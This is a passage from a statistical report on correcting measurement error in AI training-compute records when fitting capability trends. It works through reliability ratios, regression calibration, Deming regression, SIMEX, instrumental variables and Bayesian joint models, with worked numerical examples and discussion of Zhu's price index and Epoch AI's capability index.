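An analyst who knows how large the errors in compute are can correct for regression dilution, and the confidence labels show roughly how large they are. The earlier example with Likely errors can serve as a test. True compute is spread evenly over three orders of magnitude (OOM), scores scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the fitted slope is 6.7 points per OOM instead of the true 10. All results for this example are this report's own calculations, and they apply to very large samples unless a number of models is given.

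The records alone give the variance of recorded compute (1.12), the variance of the scores (100) and the covariance between the two (7.5). The fitted slope is 7.5 ÷ 1.12 = 6.7. The error variance, 0.37, comes from the Likely label.

### Dividing by the reliability ratio

The simplest correction subtracts the error variance from the recorded variance, which leaves the variance of true compute:

1.12 − 0.37 = 0.75

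The reliability ratio is therefore 0.75 ÷ 1.12 = 0.67, and dividing the fitted slope by it gives 6.7 ÷ 0.67 = 10. Carroll and Ruppert (2002) call this the correction for attenuation in *Introduction and Outline*, their course notes on measurement error.

When the regression also includes date, the correct divisor is the conditional reliability. In the ten-year example with Likely errors, the fit gave 6.3 points per OOM and 7.3 points per year. Dividing 6.3 by the conditional reliability of 0.63 gives the true value of 10 points per OOM. The date coefficient then falls to its true value of 4.8, because compute now accounts for more of the yearly gain. Dividing by the simple reliability of 0.93 instead would give 6.8 points per OOM and an estimate of algorithmic progress still at about 10× a year, when the true rate is 3× (own calculation).

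A reliability ratio from one dataset can't be reused in another, even if the records are equally good, because it depends on the spread of true compute. The error variance should be carried over instead. If the models spanned one order of magnitude instead of three, Likely errors would reduce the slope to 1.8, and dividing that by 0.67 would give 2.7, far below 10.

### Regression calibration

Dividing by a single ratio ignores the differences between labels. Regression calibration instead corrects each record before the fit, replacing the recorded value with the best estimate of the true one:

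estimated true value = mean + reliability × (recorded value − mean)

The correction moves each record toward the mean, here 10²⁴·⁵ FLOP, and moves less reliable records further. The table shows the effect on a model recorded at 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Label | Reliability | Compute after calibration (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.89 | 6.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | 0.67 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Speculative | 0.47 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

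An ordinary fit to the calibrated values gives a slope of 10. If all the records are Likely, this is the same as dividing the uncorrected slope by 0.67. If each label covers a third of the models, the uncorrected slope is 6.3 and the calibrated slope is still 10. The Speculative models have less influence on the calibrated slope because calibration moves them closer to the middle. *The Price of Intelligence*, the study of AI model prices, also uses a form of calibration.

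The method works because, as Carroll and Ruppert show, the average score of models with a given record depends only on their average true compute. This holds only if the record contains no information about the score beyond what true compute provides. Compute inferred from benchmark scores does not meet this condition. If an analyst inferred every figure from a correct reference line, the fitted slope would already be correct, at 10. The errors would have a standard deviation of 0.5 OOM, and correcting for them as if they were classical would raise the slope to 13.3.

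The correction also depends on which mean a record moves toward. Speculative records are common among the largest models, so suppose their true compute averages 10²⁵·⁵ FLOP, with the same spread as before. A Speculative record of 10²⁶ FLOP should then move to 5.5 × 10²⁵, rather than to 1.6 × 10²⁵. If the regression includes date, each record should move toward the compute expected for its release date.

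Calibrated values can also be poor estimates for individual models. Calibration changes a Likely record of 10²⁷ FLOP to 1.5 × 10²⁶, but the true average for such records is about 6 × 10²⁵, and no model in the example used more than 10²⁶. These discrepancies don't bias a straight line fitted to all the models, but they could distort a curve, including one meant to detect a plateau.

### Deming regression

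Deming regression, named after the statistician W. Edwards Deming, allows for errors on both axes at once. It needs only the ratio of their variances:

δ = variance of vertical errors ÷ variance of horizontal errors

The slope is

b = [s_yy − δs_ww + √((s_yy − δs_ww)² + 4δs_wy²)] ÷ 2s_wy

where s_ww and s_yy are the variances of recorded compute and of the scores, and s_wy is their covariance. In the example, the vertical variance is 5² = 25, so δ is 25 ÷ 0.37, or about 68. The formula gives

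b = (24.3 + 125.7) ÷ 15 = 10

Laboratories use the method to compare two instruments that measure the same samples. *Incorrect least-squares regression coefficients in method-comparison analysis* tested three methods on a line of known slope and found Deming's the most useful. According to the paper, ordinary least squares goes significantly wrong when the standard deviation of a single horizontal measurement reaches 0.2 times that of the whole dataset. With classical errors, a ratio of 0.2 makes the slope 4% too low. The ratio is 0.57 in the example and would be 0.33 even with Confident records.

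When two instruments measure the same samples, most of the scatter comes from the instruments. But AI models also differ for reasons unrelated to measurement. One developer has better data or algorithms than another, so two models with the same true compute get different scores even on a perfect test. The 25 in the numerator of δ has to include these differences. If an analyst repeats the benchmark, finds that scores vary by only 2 points between runs, and uses 2² = 4 instead, the formula treats the remaining scatter as error in the compute records and overcorrects the slope to 12.6.

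Some software offers orthogonal regression, which sets δ to 1 and so assumes the errors on the two axes are equal in whatever units the analyst has chosen. In the example, it gives a slope of 13.3 with scores in points out of 100, which is a large overcorrection. If the same scores are written as fractions of 1, it gives the equivalent of 6.7, which is no correction.

An analyst who knows the error variance of compute has little reason to use Deming regression, because they can divide the estimated slope by the reliability ratio without knowing anything about the vertical scatter. Deming regression is more useful when the analyst knows only the ratio of the two variables' error variances, which is seldom the case with AI data.

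### SIMEX

Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), which Cook and Stefanski introduced in 1992, estimates the effect of measurement error by adding more of it. As Stefanski and Cook (1993) describe it in *Simulation-Extrapolation*, the analyst adds random noise to the recorded values, repeats the fit and notes how far the estimate moves. The analyst does this many times for each amount of noise and averages the results to smooth out chance variation, then fits a curve to the averages and extends it back to zero error.

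Wu and colleagues note that the method needs additive errors, which the logarithmic scale provides. In the example, the analyst adds noise with a variance of 0.37, then 0.74.

| Added noise, as a multiple of the original error variance | Slope | 1 ÷ slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 0.149 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.199 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.248 |

The original records already contain one unit of error, so a dataset without error corresponds to −1 on this scale. A quadratic curve through the three slopes reaches 9.0 at −1, which removes about 70% of the bias. The true curve bends more sharply as it approaches −1, while a quadratic keeps the same curvature. Stefanski and Cook explain that quadratics therefore tend to undercorrect, and more so when the analyst adds more noise. With added variances of 0, 2 and 4 times the original, the quadratic would reach only 8.6.

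A better curve removes the bias. In the table's last column, the reciprocals of the slopes rise by equal steps of about 0.05, so they lie on a straight line. Extending that line back one step gives 0.100, or a slope of exactly 10. This works because the dilution formula is known for a straight-line fit, but then simple division would also correct the slope. In the more complicated problems where SIMEX is useful, the analyst usually has to guess the shape of the curve.

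The guess does more harm when the errors are large. The quadratic gives 9.9 with Confident records but 7.2 with Speculative ones. Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, found the same pattern in simulated medical data. They gave both methods correct information about the error variance and tested many levels of reliability and many sample sizes. The median bias was 0.8% for regression calibration and −19% for SIMEX. In linear regression, SIMEX was biased whenever the reliability was below 0.8. Its 95% intervals also contained the true value less often as the sample grew, because they narrowed around a biased estimate. With 10,000 observations, only 53% did.

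SIMEX is still useful when no correction formula exists, because the analyst can apply it to an S-shaped curve or another complicated fit without deriving one. It can also add a different amount of noise to each record, depending on the record's label. *Assessing the suitability of summary data for two-sample Mendelian randomization analyses* did this with genetic data in which the error varied from point to point. SIMEX proved more dependable there than dividing by an estimated reliability, which gave unstable results because the estimate was sometimes close to zero.

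The theory requires the estimate to change smoothly with the recorded values. Studies that first pick out record-setting models, like MIRI's analysis of catch-up progress, don't meet this condition, because a small change in one compute figure can add or remove a record. Running the simulation step alone could still show how sensitive such a study is to further error.

### Bounds that need no error size

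An analyst who doesn't trust any estimate of the error size can still find limits for the slope. The ordinary fit of score on compute is correct if all the scatter comes from the scores, and in the example it gives 6.7 points per OOM. The reverse fit, of compute on score, is correct if all the scatter comes from compute. Its slope is 7.5 ÷ 100 = 0.075 OOM per point, or 13.3 points per OOM. The true slope lies between 6.7 and 13.3.

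The upper limit equals the lower one divided by the share of variance the fit explains. That share is about one half here, so the upper limit is about twice the lower one. If the fit explained 90% of the variance, the upper limit would be 11% above the lower one. Sampling error widens the range. With 100 models, the 95% interval for the lower limit starts at about 5.4, and the 95% interval for the upper limit ends at about 16.6.

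The same method works when date is in the regression, provided the dates are accurate. In the ten-year example with Likely errors and 5 points of scatter, the two fits give 6.3 and 13.9 points per OOM. These limits correspond to algorithmic progress of 14× and 1.4× a year, while the true rate is 3× (own calculation). The range is wide, but it rules out zero progress and the very high rates that a joint regression on Speculative data can produce.

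The bounds require errors in compute to be classical and unrelated to the scatter in the scores. They can fail if the records include compute figures inferred from benchmarks. They can also fail if developers with better algorithms systematically use more compute, because the scatter in the scores is then related to true compute.

### When the assumed error size is wrong

The main risk in correcting a slope is assuming the wrong error size. The next table shows the division method's results for the example under different assumed error sizes. The actual errors have a standard deviation of 0.61 OOM in every case.

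| Assumed standard deviation (OOM) | Implied reliability | Corrected slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 0.30 (Confident) | 0.92 | 7.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.78 | 8.6 |
| 0.61 (Likely) | 0.67 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 0.56 | 11.9 |
| 0.91 (Speculative) | 0.26 | 26 |

Assuming too little error leaves some of the original bias but never makes the estimate worse than no correction, whereas assuming too much can make it worse without limit. Treating the Likely records as Speculative gives a slope of 26, which is much further from the truth than the uncorrected 6.7. At an assumed standard deviation of 1.06 OOM, the error would account for all the variance in the records, and the formula would divide by zero.

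The upper bound of 13.3 corresponds to an error of 0.75 OOM, so the data rule out errors as large as 0.91 OOM. A slope of 26 therefore implies that the assumed error was too large or that some of it was not classical.

Both mistakes are plausible in AI data because the labels are coarse. If records labelled Likely had errors of 0.5 OOM, the uncorrected slope would be 7.5, and a correction based on the label would raise it to 11.9. Some of the error is Berkson error, which needs no correction. If half the error variance at the Likely level is Berkson and half is classical, the uncorrected slope is again 7.5. Correcting for only the classical half raises it to 10, but correcting for all the error variance raises it to 14.9.

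A sensible response is to try several error sizes and report all the results. Goldstein, cited in the CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/errsvars*, suggests repeating the analysis with reliability ratios of 1, 0.75 and 0.65, which would give slopes of 6.7, 8.9 and 10.3 in the example. These ratios are too high for studies of similar-sized models, where even Confident records can have ratios below 0.5. A better method is to vary the error variance and calculate the ratio for each dataset.

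Nab and Groenwold draw the error variance at random from a range of plausible values, with the most likely value drawn most often. They illustrate this with data on blood pressure and kidney function in pregnant women. They assumed an error variance of about 48 for a single blood-pressure reading, with limits of 37 and 59. The uncorrected slope was 1.18, and the calibrated slopes ranged from 1.75 to 2.38, so the correction mattered whichever value in the range was right.

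### Wider intervals

Dividing a slope by the reliability ratio also increases its margin of error by the same factor. With 100 models, the uncorrected 95% interval in the example runs from 5.4 to 8.0. The corrected interval, from about 8 to 12, is about 50% wider but contains the true slope.

That interval treats the error size as known. If the standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 OOM, combining the lowest and highest results gives a range of about 7 to 14. In the blood-pressure study, where Nab and Groenwold estimated the error variance from repeated readings, calibration changed the interval from 0.14–2.23 to 0.22–4.23, nearly doubling its width.

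For small samples, the extra uncertainty can outweigh the reduction in bias. Nab (2023), in *Correction methods for measurement error in epidemiologic research*, compares corrected and uncorrected slopes by their average squared error, which counts both bias and random variation. Correction removes the bias but increases the variance, dividing it by the square of the reliability ratio. In the example with Likely errors, correction is better with as few as six models if the reliability is known exactly. For Confident records that span only one order of magnitude, correction needs more than 20 models to be better. More models are needed when the reliability must also be estimated. In Nab's simulations, calibration performed poorly with reliabilities below 0.2 and samples smaller than 150.

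Corrections can perform worse on real data than in the simulations. Nab used a study that measured people's energy expenditure with both a wearable device and a questionnaire. In the device data, burning an extra 1,000 kilocalories a day went with a lean body mass 3.2 percentage points higher. The questionnaire data gave a slope of −0.7, which has the wrong sign. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.10, and calibrating the questionnaire against the device magnified the slope to −18.7. One method put the 95% interval at −57 to 19, and another at −270 to 217.

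### When to leave a slope uncorrected

The uncorrected slope is still the right one for predicting from a new record that is about as reliable as the old ones. Suppose the models in the example average 15 points, and a new one has a Likely record of 10²⁶ FLOP, 1.5 OOM above the mean. The uncorrected slope predicts 15 + 6.7 × 1.5 = 25 points, which is right on average. The corrected slope would predict 30, which is 5 points too high.

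If the developer disclosed that the model used 10²⁶ FLOP, the right prediction would be 30. For a Confident record, the best straight-line prediction is in between, at 28.4. A forecaster can handle all three cases by calibrating the new record according to its own reliability and then applying the corrected slope.

Correction is also unnecessary for testing whether compute has any effect. Classical error shrinks a slope but can't create one, so the ordinary test of a zero slope remains valid, as Carroll and Ruppert note, although it is less likely to detect a real effect. The test is not valid for the date coefficient in a joint regression, because that coefficient absorbs part of the effect of compute.

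Errors in release dates seldom justify a correction when the data cover several years. In the earlier example, with three-month errors over five years, the reliability was 0.97. *Does Timing Matter?* (Sherlock, Boon and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem in biological experiments, where scientists take measurements slightly earlier or later than planned. In simulations of five common types of model, ignoring the timing errors often did little harm. The main exceptions were systems that oscillate, where the errors made the swings look smaller than they were. A steady exponential trend doesn't oscillate, but date errors could make a sudden jump in compute look more gradual than it was.

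## Corrections from second estimates and joint models

The corrections so far require the analyst to assume an error size. If each AI model has two independent estimates of its compute, the analyst can measure the error size instead. With only one estimate, the analyst can build a statistical model of the whole process that treats the true values as unknowns to estimate. The figures below are this report's own calculations unless a source is named. They use the main example from the previous section, in which Likely errors reduce a true slope of 10 points per order of magnitude (OOM) to 6.7, and they apply to very large samples unless a number of models is given.

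### Two estimates of the same compute

Suppose an analyst estimates each model's compute once from its hardware and once by counting operations. On the logarithmic scale, the hardware estimate is w₁ = x + u₁ and the operations count is w₂ = x + u₂, where x is the true value. If the two errors are unrelated to each other and to x, the estimates vary together only because true compute varies:

cov(w₁, w₂) = var(x)

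Whatever variance the hardware estimates have beyond this is error:

var(u₁) = var(w₁) − cov(w₁, w₂)

In the example, if the hardware estimates have errors at the Likely level and the operation counts have errors at the Confident level, the hardware estimates have a variance of 1.12 and a covariance of 0.75 with the operation counts. Subtracting the covariance from the variance gives an error variance of 0.37, the correct figure for Likely errors, so the analyst can find it without the label. An error that is the same for every model, such as a constant factor of two, drops out of both formulas.

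Medical researchers get second readings by measuring people again. *Data Fusion for Errors-in-Variables* (2026) cites a study of regression dilution that used repeat measurements of 2,858 variables in up to 49,000 participants of UK Biobank, a large British health study. Paired estimates are much rarer in AI data, because Epoch AI could apply both methods to only a few models. With ten pairs, the 95% interval for the error variance runs from about half the estimate to more than three times it.

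Those few models are also among the best documented. Their two estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7, whereas two estimates with independent errors at the Confident level would typically differ by a factor of up to 2.7. This suggests that the Confident label overstates the errors for such models, but the comparison doesn't show how large the errors are for closed models. The same problem arises in medicine, where *Data Fusion for Errors-in-Variables* cites work on the challenges of applying error estimates from one group of people to another.

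A true value is more informative than a second estimate. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) describes methods that calculate the correction from the subset of records for which researchers have both true and predicted values. For training compute, these pairs would come from developers who disclose a figure after analysts have estimated it, as DeepSeek did for R1. Such disclosures are rare, and the developers who make them may not be typical.

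### One estimate as an instrument for the other

The analyst can also go straight to the corrected slope by using the operations count as an instrument for the hardware estimate. An instrument is a variable that is related to the true value but not to the error in its measurement or to the unexplained part of the outcome. The slope is

b = cov(w₂, y) ÷ cov(w₂, w₁)

where y is the score. The top of the fraction is k × var(x), and the bottom is var(x), so the result is k. In the example it is 7.5 ÷ 0.75 = 10. The method also works when the regression includes date, because the analyst can first remove the dependence on date from all three variables.

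The hardware estimate can also serve as the instrument for the operations count. The slope is then cov(w₁, y) ÷ cov(w₁, w₂), which equals the ordinary slope on the hardware estimate divided by its estimated reliability. If all the errors are classical, both versions give 10. If the hardware errors are Berkson, perhaps because the analyst entered a typical utilization for every model, using the operations count as the instrument overcorrects and gives 14.9, while using the hardware estimate still gives 10. A large difference between the two results therefore means that something is wrong with at least one set of estimates.

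Using a second estimate as an instrument requires more models than dividing the slope by a correction factor based on a known error size. The 95% interval for the slope is about 8 to 12 with 100 models that have both estimates, and about 6 to 14 with 20.

The method fails if the two estimates share an error. An analyst who has no token count may work one out from the guessed training time, the number of chips and the rate at which such chips process text. The operations count then repeats the hardware estimate in another form, and if the guessed time is twice the true one, both figures are too high by the same factor. A single press report that supplies both the cluster size and the parameter count can have the same effect. The covariance now includes the variance of the shared error:

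b → k × var(x) ÷ (var(x) + var(shared error))

If half the error variance of Likely records is shared, the instrument gives 8.0 instead of 10. If all of it is shared, the slope stays at 6.7 and the two estimates agree perfectly, so the records look free of error.

Agreement between the two versions of the instrument doesn't rule out this error, because both are too low by the same amount. The analyst has to trace each figure to its origin.

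For closed models, the second estimate often comes from benchmark scores, as it does for GPT-4.5, so its error is related to the outcome. If the analyst derived every second estimate from benchmark scores using a straight reference line, then used those estimates as the instrument when fitting the same scores, the formula would give 13.3. This is the same upper bound that the reverse fit gave in the previous section, so the second estimates would add no information.

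### A joint model in layers

A Bayesian model can combine all of this evidence. The analyst gives each unknown a prior, a probability distribution that describes what is plausible before seeing the data. The data then turn the priors into posteriors, which describe what is plausible afterwards. A joint model for AI trends could have these layers:

| Layer | Equation |
|---|---|
| True compute | xᵢ = c + g × tᵢ + spread |
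| Recorded compute | wᵢ = xᵢ + error, with its size set by the label |
| Recorded date | dᵢ = tᵢ + error |
| Capability | yᵢ = a + k × xᵢ + m × tᵢ + scatter |

Here xᵢ and tᵢ are the true compute and date of model i. The growth rate g and the slopes k and m describe relations between true values. Bayesian linear regressions with measurement error are easy to build in the Stan program, according to *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* (2026).

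A separate true value for every model can be estimated along with the slope if the trend is a straight line and the error sizes are known. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* explains why. N models give 2N observations for N + 1 unknowns, all the true values have to fit one line, and no true value can be far from its recorded value without becoming improbable. In this simple case, the method is Deming regression. The paper extends the idea to neural networks and finds that the correction works best when the errors are less than about half the spread of the true values. Likely errors are 0.7 of the spread in the main example, so a flexible curve fitted to such records could remain biased.

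The joint model uses the score to help estimate an AI model's compute. In the example, calibration alone moves a Likely record of 10²⁶ FLOP to 3.2 × 10²⁵. If the AI model scored 30 points, as expected for 10²⁶ FLOP, the joint estimate is 5.6 × 10²⁵. If it scored only 20, the estimate is 1.8 × 10²⁵. This resembles inferring compute from benchmarks, but the joint model also uses the recorded figure, keeps the uncertainty in each estimate, and estimates the slope at the same time instead of taking it from an earlier fit.

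### Turning labels into error distributions

The simplest choice is to give each record a normal error with the standard deviation for its label. But a normal distribution assigns almost no probability to gross mistakes. Counting the inactive parameters of DeepSeek-V3, for example, makes its compute 18 times too high. If the record were labelled Confident, the probability of an error that large or larger would be about 1 in 28,000 under a normal distribution, and about 1 in 170 under a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same 90% interval. Using the t distribution therefore reduces the influence of one such mistake on the fitted line.

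The analyst can also treat the standard deviation for each label as an unknown with its own prior, but the records may not narrow it down much. If true compute, errors and scatter are all normally distributed, every slope between the earlier bounds of 6.7 and 13.3 fits the example equally well. The posterior for the slope then depends on the prior for the error size. Having several labels helps if they all share the same true slope, because the less reliable groups should then show flatter slopes.

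A joint model needs a separate term for any error shared by several AI models, such as a single unknown utilization for all the estimates based on the same assumed figure. Rounding dates to the month matters little, but a changing lag between the end of training and release is harder to handle, because release dates and compute alone cannot distinguish a shrinking lag from faster growth in training compute. The posterior for the change in lag is therefore essentially the analyst's prior.

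### Missing models and the prior on the trend

A model without a compute estimate can stay in the analysis, with its compute inferred from its date, its score and any known limits. Suppose the trend puts a model at 10²⁵ FLOP, with a spread of 0.8 OOM, and the analyst knows only that it used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The average of its possible compute values on the logarithmic scale is then about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Models like this help to measure how fast capability rises each year, but they do little to show how much of the rise comes from compute and how much from algorithms.

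Filling the gaps this way relies on the doubtful assumption that models without compute estimates resemble models of the same date and score that have them. A commenter on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* guesses that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. If developers are more likely to withhold figures for their largest training runs, the filled-in values will be too low. Repeating the fit with higher guesses, as in the earlier check for a false plateau, would test this.

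The prior on the trend matters most where the records are poor. If the joint model allows only a straight line, it places missing AI models around that line and pulls uncertain ones toward it, so it cannot show a plateau. Suppose the trend predicts 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a new leading AI model, with a spread of 0.4 OOM, and the AI model has a Speculative record of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The joint estimate is 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, much closer to the trend than to the record.

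If the model lets the growth rate change, the problem becomes the choice of prior for that change. Suppose growth halved on the logarithmic scale a year ago, from 5× to 2.2× a year, and ten models have come out since. The analyst knows the old trend and the date of the break, and errors in the compute data are the only source of scatter. The analyst's prior for the change in growth is normal and centred on zero. The table gives the growth rate the analyst would estimate on average.

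| Standard deviation of the prior (OOM per year) | Confident records | Likely records | Speculative records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0× | 4.7× | 4.8× |
| 0.5 | 2.4× | 2.9× | 3.3× |

The slowdown almost disappears with the narrow prior and Speculative records, but the estimate is close to the truth with the wide prior and Confident records. An analyst who publishes only one of these results is in effect choosing the answer, and should instead repeat the fit with several priors.

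### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation reaches a similar goal in separate steps. The analyst draws a plausible true value for each model, runs the ordinary regression on the drawn values, and repeats both steps perhaps 20 times. The final slope is the average of the 20 slopes. Under Rubin's rules, its variance is the average of the slope variances estimated in each regression, plus (1 + 1/20) times the variance between the 20 slopes.

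The draws must use the outcome. Suppose the analyst draws each model's compute from the calibrated distribution for its record but ignores its score. The drawn values have the right spread, with a variance of 0.75. But the random part of each draw has nothing to do with the score, so the covariance between compute and score falls from 7.5 to 5.0. The slope is

5.0 ÷ 0.75 = 6.7

This is exactly the slope without any correction. The procedure has widened the interval and left the bias where it was.

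Many analysts would use a simpler procedure, which does worse. They would draw each model's compute from the interval for its label, centred on the recorded value, and refit the line many times. This adds a second error to records that already contain one, and the slope falls to 5.0. This procedure is the first step of SIMEX without the extrapolation that corrects the bias.

Draws that use both the record and the score restore the slope to 10. To make them, the analyst needs to know how compute affects the score, which is what the regression is meant to estimate. A joint model solves this by estimating the slope and the true values together. If the later regression includes date, the draws have to use date as well.

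### Zhu's price index

Capability is the badly measured variable in the nearest worked example from AI research. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu asks how fast the price of using AI models fell from January 2025 to July 2026, after adjusting for quality improvements. New models tend to launch at prices close to those of the weaker models they surpass, so tracking the price of each existing model misses most of the decline and gives an annual fall of only 0.07 in the natural logarithm of price.

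Zhu instead regressed log prices on capability and the month of sale, so the changes between months show how prices moved at constant capability. The capability figures come from 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models, and their standard errors range from 0.033 to 3.337, with a median of 0.135. Zhu compared three ways of treating this error, first using all ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, then leaving out six suspect ones.

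| Treatment of capability | Price gradient | Annual log decline, all ten benchmarks | Annual log decline, six removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputed draws | 0.56 | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.82 | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| No correction | 1.00 | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

Brackets show 95% intervals. The price gradient, shown for all ten benchmarks, is the median increase in log price for each standard deviation of capability. With these benchmarks, the declines mean that prices fell by about 40%, 53% and 59% a year.

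The differences come from the gradient. The average listed price rose slightly, by 0.07 a year in logs, while the average capability of the models on sale rose by nearly 1.5 standard deviations over the period. The quality-adjusted price decline is the value of that capability gain at the estimated gradient, minus the price rise. A flatter gradient makes the gain worth less, so the estimated decline is slower.

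Zhu had committed to using the imputed draws before the analysis. The draws were based on benchmark scores alone, without prices, so they flattened the gradient, as Zhu acknowledges. The typical gradient was 0.61 times the uncorrected one. This is the bias described above, with price as the outcome.

The calibration result is more surprising, because calibrating for classical errors in a simple regression should make the gradient steeper, and here it fell from 1.00 uncorrected to 0.82. Zhu notes that calibration assumes classical errors that are unrelated to price, and reports that the calibrated rates lie between the other two, but does not explain why.

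One possible reason is that the calibration and the regression compared different sets of models. Zhu's main version moved each uncertain capability figure toward the average for models that entered the market in the same month. This reduces differences within an entry group and preserves differences between groups. But the price regression compares all old and new models on sale in a month, and newer groups offer more capability at similar prices. After calibration, a larger share of the remaining variation in capability is between groups, where it has little effect on price, so the gradient can fall.

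Zhu's figures make this plausible. The variance of true capability was 0.825 around a single overall average and 0.275 around the monthly averages, so the variance between the monthly groups was about 0.55. If all groups had the same average price, calibration would flatten the gradient whenever the variance between groups exceeded the true variance within them. With these figures, the gradient would fall by 20% if the error variance equalled the true variance within groups, and by 9% if it were a third as large. The gradient actually fell by 18%.

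This can't be the whole explanation, because the decline was slower still, at 0.63, when Zhu calibrated toward a single overall average, which removes the mismatch. Differences in precision may explain part of that result. The median standard error was 0.197 for models released in 2024 and 0.097 for those released in 2026, so calibration pulls older, weaker models up toward the overall average more than it pulls newer ones down. That would reduce the measured gain in capability. Another possibility is that price rises faster with estimated capability among poorly tested models, whose influence calibration reduces. Zhu does not test these explanations or claim to know which of the three treatments is right.

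Removing the six benchmarks mattered as much as the treatment of random error. Zhu flagged them because they worked differently for models released in different years, which would happen if newer models had trained on the questions. Without them, the ranking of models hardly changed (correlation 0.998), but the uncorrected gradient fell from 1.00 to 0.48, and the three declines were within 0.04 of each other. Any distortion from contaminated benchmarks is systematic, so none of the treatments of random error would have removed it.

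### Epoch AI's Bayesian capability index

Epoch AI adopted a Bayesian method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in November 2026. Álvarez and Barry write in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026) that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the calculation. The expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is

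1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The method estimates every C, D and α together, allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and gives each model a 90% interval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models have no uncertainty, and the intervals for all the others describe their position relative to them.

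The method cannot use scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H objects to this step in the title of a November 2026 post, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The choice of replacement values could matter because the curve is flat near the top. On the benchmark ARC-AGI, where α is 0.21, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to 22 points above. A model's scores on other benchmarks limit the effect.

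The index uses only benchmark scores. Epoch AI makes no assumption about how capability relates to compute or release date, and Ho and colleagues also left both out of the framework they developed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. This avoids circularity, since an index built on the assumption that newer or larger models are better would tend to confirm it. But the new method doesn't correct errors in compute or dates, so likely errors in compute would flatten the slope of the ECI on compute as much as before.

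The same applies to trends over time. In a table that predates the Bayesian method, Epoch AI gives o1-mini an index value of 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0, and a single release date. The interval's width equals about four months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year, but it does not include uncertainty about which date to assign the model.

If a study uses the Bayesian capability index to explain an outcome such as prices or revenue, draws from the index would have the same flaw as Zhu's imputed draws, because they are made without data on the outcome.

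### Compute trends

No published study appears to have corrected an AI compute trend with an instrumental variable, a joint model or multiple imputation. *Hugging Carbon* reports error margins for training emissions, a closely related subject, but does not correct a fitted trend. Such a study may still exist, since the methods go by different names in different fields.

Such corrections are rare in other fields too. *The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI May Be Inflated* (2026), a brain-imaging paper, says that researchers seldom use them outside the disciplines that developed them. It cites a textbook's explanation that the methods require an error variance, which is often unavailable. For compute, Epoch AI's labels supply at least a rough error variance. The database lacks a separate column for each estimate of the same model, with the evidence behind it, which an analyst would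 need to check whether two estimates are independent.
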